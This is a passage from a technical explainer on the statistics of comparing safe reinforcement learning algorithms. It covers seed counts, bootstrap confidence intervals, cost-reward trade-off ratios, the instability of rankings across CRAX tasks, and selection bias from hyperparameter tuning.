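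This requires the reward and cost of every seed, which is six numbers per algorithm and task in a study with three seeds. Published means and standard deviations are not enough.

Three seeds are also too few for the bootstrap to work well. It can draw three agents from three in only 27 equally likely ways. In one draw out of nine, all three are the same agent, so the standard deviation is zero and the pessimistic bound equals the mean. The middle 95 per cent of bootstrap means runs from the lowest of the three results to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true mean only 75 per cent of the time.

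The ordinary bootstrap never produces an unbounded interval, so it has the same weakness as error propagation when the reward drop may be zero. Franz recommends Hwang's version, which bootstraps Fieller's T instead of the ratio. It estimates from the data how large T can plausibly be, then solves the same quadratic equation. In Franz's simulations, all the bootstrap methods gave intervals that were slightly too narrow with samples smaller than 15.

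### What happens when researchers train more agents

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of TRPO, identical except for their seeds, on a simulated running robot. Averaging the runs in two groups of five gave two clearly separate learning curves, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. A reader who saw the curves labelled as two algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

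Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly such uncertainty shrinks in safe reinforcement learning. They trained all eight of their algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. For each number of seeds, they computed the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over algorithms, tasks, and reward and cost:

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
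|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the algorithms remained unclear. Using more than five seeds helped only a little.

The steep early fall can make five seeds look better than they are. Between two and five seeds, the standard error shrinks by only 37 per cent. The rest of the fall presumably comes from the multiplier, which in the usual formula drops from 12.7 to 2.8 as the estimate of σ improves. The multiplier has little further to fall after five seeds, and from then on halving the interval takes about four times as many seeds. An interval of 22 per cent is also wide for a comparison. If two algorithms each have an interval that wide, their means must differ by about 31 per cent before the interval for the difference excludes zero.

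On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and later runs gave different results. A reader can't tell from a three-seed interval alone whether this will happen. Tomilin and colleagues note that on the hardest tasks an agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy, which keeps the interval at about 30 per cent even with 20 seeds.

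Running twenty seeds was practical because the simulator runs on a GPU. The main benchmark took two weeks on a single GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same runs in Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

### Borrowing strength from many tasks

When training is slow, one way to manage with few seeds is to combine results from many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularized two tools for this in reinforcement learning. The interquartile mean is taken over the pooled runs from all tasks. The stratified bootstrap resamples runs within each task before computing the overall score, so every task keeps its weight.

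"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical study would have reported. The usual summary at the time, the median score over the games, needed 50 to 100 runs per game to become reliable, while most published studies had used three or five. The interquartile mean varied much less. Bootstrap intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three, even though three runs on each of 26 games give 78 results.

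Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published claims on other benchmarks. On 16 procedurally generated games, they calculated how likely each new algorithm was to beat an older one it was said to improve on. Many of the probabilities were between 50 and 70 per cent, and one was between 40 and 50. They advise reporting intervals and probabilities like these instead of a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". The seed counts above are based on that kind of verdict, so they are best used for planning a study.

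The stratified bootstrap helps only with an overall score. It cannot make a ranking on SafetyCarButton1 more certain, because seeds from the other tasks give no information about how agents trained on that task differ.

### More seeds, more episodes or more maps

A run's score also depends on the luck of testing and on where the agent is tested. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources for two agents that search a small grid for a red ball. One network had a memory and the other did not. Each was trained with the same 30 seeds and tested on 64 maps, and each finished agent then repeated the test three times. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r tests per map, the variance of the average score is

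$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_sn_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_sn_mn_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}.$$

The second term covers maps that suit some trained agents better than others. The last term covers maps that are harder for every agent, and it applies only to claims about new maps. More seeds reduce the first three terms but not the last.

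For success rates on the fixed set of maps, the number of seeds mattered most. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points between the networks took 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points took 11, and a gap of 5 points took 43. Testing each agent three times instead of once only reduced the requirement for the 5-point gap from 43 seeds to 36.

Reveron-Fonseca also tried a pass-or-fail measure of whether an agent had learned the task well enough to reach a threshold. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that passed required 93 seeds. About three-quarters of the variation came from luck during testing, so testing each agent three times reduced the number of seeds needed to 46. A cost limit is also pass-or-fail, so an agent whose average cost is near a limit of 25 can pass one test and fail the next.

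For claims about new maps, more seeds were sometimes useless. The variance between maps for the network without memory was 0.0911, so with 64 maps the last term alone gives an interval of

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0911}{64}}=\pm7.4\ \text{percentage points}.$$

Adding seeds alone could not narrow this interval to 5 points, because that would take about 140 maps. For the gap between the two networks, a 5-point interval required 21 seeds on the fixed maps and 178 seeds for new maps.

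Because the layout of SafetyPointGoal1 changes every episode, extra evaluation episodes add both tests and maps, but they all come from the same task. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variation in scores among tasks, settings, seeds and episodes for several relatives of SAC. On tasks with continuous actions, differences between tasks accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation for methods that learn from one step of reward at a time, and 24 to 45 per cent for methods that use several steps at once. More seeds cannot reduce this part of the variation when estimating how an algorithm performs on tasks in general. According to the study, a method that fails everywhere also shows little variation between seeds, so a small seed share is not a sign of quality.

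### How often each algorithm ranks first

A ranking needs less than a precise value for each ratio. It needs to be known how often the order would change if someone repeated the study. The bootstrap can estimate this directly from the results of every seed:

1. Record the reward and cost of each trained agent, including the baseline's agents, and keep the two numbers together.
2. Draw as many agents as there are seeds, with replacement, for each algorithm and for the baseline. Use the same baseline draw for all the algorithms. If the algorithms share seeds, draw the same seeds for each.
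3. Recompute the means and standard deviations, and from them the trade-off ratio and the pessimistic ratio.
4. Rank the algorithms by each ratio. Put invalid ones last, and put those that dominate the baseline above those that gave up reward.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and report how often each algorithm takes each rank and how often it is invalid.

Step 4 makes the procedure usable when the reward drop may be zero, because an algorithm no longer moves from first place to last when its ratio jumps from 50 to −50. Sharing seeds in step 2 reduces the number needed only if seeds that give one algorithm a good ratio tend to do the same for another. A correlation of 0.5 between the ratios of SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL would cut the required 900 seeds by nearly half. The correlation may well be close to zero, though, because different algorithms use their random numbers in different ways.

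*Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) presents the same idea as a table with one row per method and one column per rank. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) uses a related check for programs in which a language model repeatedly improves a solution. It bootstraps 40 seeds 2,000 times and records how often fewer seeds give a different order from all 40. This shows how many seeds would have been enough to reach the 40-seed order, but not whether that order is right, because the disagreement at 40 seeds is zero by construction.

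The shares can mislead when two algorithms are close. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) finds that the ordinary bootstrap generally does not recover the true distribution of a rank when the rank would stay uncertain even in a large sample, as it would in a tie. Each bootstrap is centred on the observed gap, so even if two algorithms are equally good, in about a fifth of studies one of them will rank first in at least 90 per cent of the draws. Drawing fewer agents than there are seeds corrects this in large samples, but three seeds are too few for this correction.

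SAC-GAIL and SafeQIL are the top two on SafetyCarButton1. As a rough estimate from the normal approximation, the procedure would rank SAC-GAIL above SafeQIL by trade-off ratio in about 56 per cent of draws. The pessimistic ratio is no more decisive, because it depends on estimated standard deviations as well as means. SafeQIL's lead of 0.05 on this measure has a standard error of about 0.20, so SafeQIL would rank above SAC-GAIL in about 59 per cent of draws.

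## Does a ranking on one task hold on others?

Training more agents makes a ranking on one task more certain, but it cannot show whether the order holds on other tasks. Three different algorithms each had the highest trade-off ratio on at least one of the four tasks that Papadopoulos and Vouros used. CRAX, the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, allows a broader check because it covers seven safety algorithms and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

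### Winners on eight tasks

The table lists the algorithm with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. The PPOCost algorithm simply subtracts cost from reward.

| Task | What the robot must do | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reach marked spots among hazards | PPOLag | FOCOPS | P3O |
| Point Push | Push a block to a goal | FOCOPS | FOCOPS | FOCOPS |
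| Point Circle | Circle inside a boundary | CRPO | CRPO | FOCOPS |
| Reacher Reach | Reach a target with an arm | PPOSauté | CRPO | FOCOPS |
| Walker Pathway | Walk without stepping on hazards | P3O | PPO | PPOCost |
| Humanoid Velocity | Move forward below a speed limit | PPOLag | P3O | PPOPID |
| Humanoid Height | Move forward under a low ceiling | PPO | P3O | P3O |
| Spider Lift | Walk with some feet off the ground | P3O | P3O | P3O |

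Every algorithm wins at least once, and only Point Push and Spider Lift have the same winner at all three levels. P3O has the most wins, with 8 of the 24, and FOCOPS follows with 6, but Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. (One of P3O's wins is empty. On Spider Lift at level 3 it earned a reward of 0.1, and the other safe algorithms earned 0.0.)

The ranking depends heavily on the type of task. All six of FOCOPS's wins came on the three Point tasks and the robot arm, while seven of P3O's eight came on walking tasks. On Spider Lift at level 1, FOCOPS earned 0.4 and P3O earned 16.6. Tomilin and colleagues describe FOCOPS as best on navigation and worst on forward locomotion.

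Even that description is too broad, because it doesn't fit Point Circle, a navigation task. FOCOPS dominates four of the six other safety algorithms on Point Push at level 1, but five of the six dominate it on Point Circle at level 1, which uses the same robot.

A study with four tasks could therefore easily have named another winner. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight CRAX tasks. P3O has the most wins across all three levels in 38 of these sets, FOCOPS in 20 and CRPO in one. The other 11 end in a tie for first.

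Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. Their agents learned from recorded data, without a safety cost. They ranked ten algorithms on 57 datasets of robot control and similar tasks, then repeated the ranking on random subsets. A different algorithm came first on both summary scores 25 per cent of the time with 10 datasets, 15 per cent with 20, and about 10 per cent with 25.

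Rankings also change between benchmarks. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method on CRAX, but Wagner and colleagues found that it often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained it with a cost limit of zero and counted an episode as safe only if it had no violations, so the stricter requirement may explain as much of the difference as the tasks do.

### Averaging the ratios

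The obvious way to get one ranking from several tasks is to average the ratios. SAC-GAIL's four trade-off ratios give

$$\frac{0.12+1.14+0.68+1.30}{4}=0.81.$$

SafeQIL's average is 0.82, so the two are nearly tied, but this result depends on how well SAC learned each task. Although the constant R_B/C_B can't affect the order within one task, in an average it acts as a weight that nobody chose, 0.559 on SafetyPointGoal1 and only 0.006 on SafetyCarPush2.

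If SAC had matched the human demonstrator's reward of 7.46 on SafetyCarPush2 with its cost unchanged, SAC-GAIL's ratio on that task would have fallen from 1.30 to 0.71 and SafeQIL's would have risen from 0.54 to 0.71. Their average ratios would then have been 0.66 for SAC-GAIL and 0.86 for SafeQIL, although neither algorithm had changed.

A task with a very small reward drop can also dominate the average. If SAC-GAIL had earned 1.40 on SafetyCarPush2 instead of 0.76, a difference smaller than its standard deviation between seeds, its ratio there would be 9.6 and its average 2.9. This happens in CRAX, where FOCOPS has a ratio between 0.6 and 2.6 on six of the eight level 1 tasks. Its ratio is the 288 mentioned earlier on Point Push, and −46 on Point Goal because it earned slightly more than PPO. The average is 31, which is far from its ratio on any of the eight tasks.

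SAC-GAIL's pessimistic ratio is invalid on the first of the four tasks and 0.88, 0.34 and 0.58 on the others. On the three tasks where both versions of the ratio exist, the variance penalty lowers SAC-GAIL's average by 42 per cent, from 1.04 to 0.60. The fall appears to be only about a quarter if the 0.60 is compared with the unpenalised average of 0.81, because that average includes the task whose pessimistic ratio is invalid.

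Leaving out invalid results also rewards failure. If SAC-GAIL's cost on SafetyPointGoal1 had varied just little enough to make the result valid, its ratio there would be close to zero, and its average would drop from 0.60 to 0.45. The effect is large enough to change the leader:

| Algorithm | Average pessimistic ratio, invalid left out | Average, invalid counted as 0 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
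| VICRL | **0.71** | 0.53 | 3.1 |
| SafeQIL | 0.64 | **0.64** | **1.5** |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2.4 |

VICRL ranks first only because the average omits the task on which it was less safe than SAC. Counting invalid results as zero removes that advantage, but it gives an algorithm slightly above the baseline's cost the same score as one with twice that cost.

### Ranks and other summaries

An average rank handles invalid results more easily, because they can share last place. It also limits the influence of any one task, since a ratio of 288 is still only a first place. By this measure SafeQIL clearly leads on the pessimistic ratio, which supports the authors' view that it is the most dependable of the five. On the ordinary ratio it only ties with SAC-GAIL:

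| Summary of the ordinary ratios | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Average cost drop divided by average reward drop | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Average rank | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The geometric mean multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root. The constants R_B/C_B then cancel when two algorithms are compared, but the method fails if any ratio is negative or missing. Averaging the drops across tasks before dividing them needs no special rule for invalid results, but it gives heavy weight to tasks where the baseline earned little. For example, VICRL's reward drop of 703 per cent on SafetyCarPush2 makes up almost three-quarters of its total reward drop over the four tasks.

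Ranks ignore the size of a lead. SAC-GAIL's narrow lead over SafeQIL on SafetyCarButton1 (0.68 to 0.64) counts for one place, and so does SafeQIL's wider lead on SafetyPointCircle2 (1.71 to 1.14). Ranks also depend on what else is in the comparison. Adding a parked robot with a ratio of 1 on every task would break their tie in average rank, giving SAC-GAIL 2.5 and SafeQIL 2.75, because the parked robot would rank above SAC-GAIL on two tasks and above SafeQIL on three.

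*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) advises against aggregate results altogether, partly because rankings and sensitivity to settings vary widely between environments. That advice is easy to follow with four tasks, since a table of reward, cost and ratio for each task takes little space. Someone who wants a robot to push boxes can then look up the pushing results. An average rank is a reasonable addition for readers with no particular task in mind.

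### Tasks where the limit does not bind

Unconstrained PPO, which is trained on reward alone, stayed below the cost limit of 25 on two CRAX tasks at level 1, with a cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. The limit therefore does not bind on these tasks. Every safety algorithm also stayed within it, so the tasks mainly compare how well the robots learn to move.

The trade-off ratio still produces a ranking on Walker Pathway, and a misleading one:

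| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 8,262 | 15.0 | – |
| P3O | 9,137 | 16.2 | invalid |
| PPOSauté | 9,095 | 17.7 | invalid |
| PPOLag | 8,974 | 16.6 | invalid |
| PPOCost | 7,164 | 7.8 | 3.61 |
| FOCOPS | 877 | 6.2 | 0.66 |
| CRPO | 1,147 | 7.3 | 0.60 |
| PPOPID | 4,633 | 12.6 | 0.36 |

The three algorithms that earned the most reward are all invalid, because their costs are one to three units above PPO's. FOCOPS gets a ratio of 0.66 with a tenth of P3O's reward. Someone who had set the acceptable cost at 25 would prefer P3O.

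The ratio would make sense here if every unit of cost mattered, even below the limit. Otherwise, a reader should first check whether the baseline's cost is already within the limit and, if it is, treat the task as a test of reward. In all four tasks in the SafeQIL study, the SAC baseline exceeds the limit, with costs ranging from 49 to 392, so the tasks also test safety.

### Better algorithms or better settings?

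When different algorithms win on different tasks, the winners may have real strengths there, or the settings may just happen to suit them. Tomilin and colleagues took their default settings from software tuned for walking-robot tasks without constraints. They varied one setting at a time on three level 1 tasks, with three seeds. The table gives rewards on Point Push. "Entropy" is the weight of a bonus for varied actions, and "clip" is the limit on each policy update.

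| Setting | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (entropy 0.005, clip 0.3) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | **50.3** |
| Entropy 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | **53.5** |
| Entropy 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | **74.5** | 29.3 |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | **82.1** | not used |

All the costs lie between 21 and 27, so the changes affect reward far more than safety. FOCOPS has a clear lead at the default settings. Lowering the clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the other three algorithms' rewards from between 25 and 34 to about 81, well above that of FOCOPS. A larger entropy bonus also reverses the order, because it raises the other three algorithms' rewards and lowers that of FOCOPS.

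FOCOPS also improved with a smaller penalty on policy changes and a longer training run, earning 71.2. If we compare each algorithm's best result from all the tests, FOCOPS trails on Point Push but leads narrowly on Point Goal and more clearly on Reacher Reach. These results partly support its reputation for navigation, but its large lead on Point Push comes from the default settings.

Giving every algorithm the same settings is therefore not necessarily fair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* sets a minimum standard of testing the same number of settings for each.

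Running more seeds cannot replace searching over settings. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds for 92 per cent of their combinations of algorithm and dataset. On robot control and similar tasks, 25 to 50 trials were enough to achieve most of the available improvement, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilise.

### Choosing settings by the reported score

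Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned their algorithms towards the same trade-off they then reported, so their ratios may suffer from selection bias. A setting can score well because it is good or because its three agents did well by chance, and picking the highest-scoring setting favours both.

If six settings of an algorithm are equally good and the ratio measured for each has a normally distributed error, the highest of the six will be, on average, 1.27 standard errors above the true value. On SafetyCarButton1, the standard error is about 0.19 for SAC-GAIL and 0.13 for SafeQIL, so choosing the best of six settings would inflate their ratios by about 0.24 and 0.16, respectively. SAC-GAIL, the less stable algorithm, would gain 0.08 more than SafeQIL, which is twice its published lead of 0.04.

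This is a rough upper estimate, because the bias shrinks if one setting really is much better than the rest. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried six values of one penalty for SAC-GAIL on each task and mention no separate seeds for tuning and final testing, so the size of the bias in their results is unknown.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, show how often tuning with few runs leads to a wrong ranking. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs of each hyperparameter setting, to establish the true order on each task. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers comparing the tuned algorithms. With three runs per setting, the order was wrong in 7 to 54 per cent of the simulated papers, depending on the task. With 30 runs the figure was still as high as 22 per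 cent on one task, and with 100 it was at most 1 per cent.

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the setting first, then training new agents with seeds that weren't used to choose it, and reporting only the new agents' results. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends keeping tuning and test seeds separate and using several of each. The new agents are as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's performance. Testing the old agents on new episodes would not be enough, because they may have been lucky in training.

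Fresh seeds do not guarantee that the chosen setting is the best one. With three tuning runs per setting, a researcher may still pick a poor setting for one algorithm and a good one for another. The fresh runs will then accurately measure the difference between a poorly tuned algorithm and a well-tuned one.

Patterson and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing one setting per algorithm for use on all tasks, based on results from all of them. With three tuning runs per setting and task, followed by 250 runs of the chosen setting, the overall order was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers, but the order on individual tasks was less reliable. One algorithm did worse than random behaviour on two tasks because no single setting suited it on every task. This method shows how well an algorithm works without tuning for each task, while the SafeQIL study tests how well it can work with such tuning.
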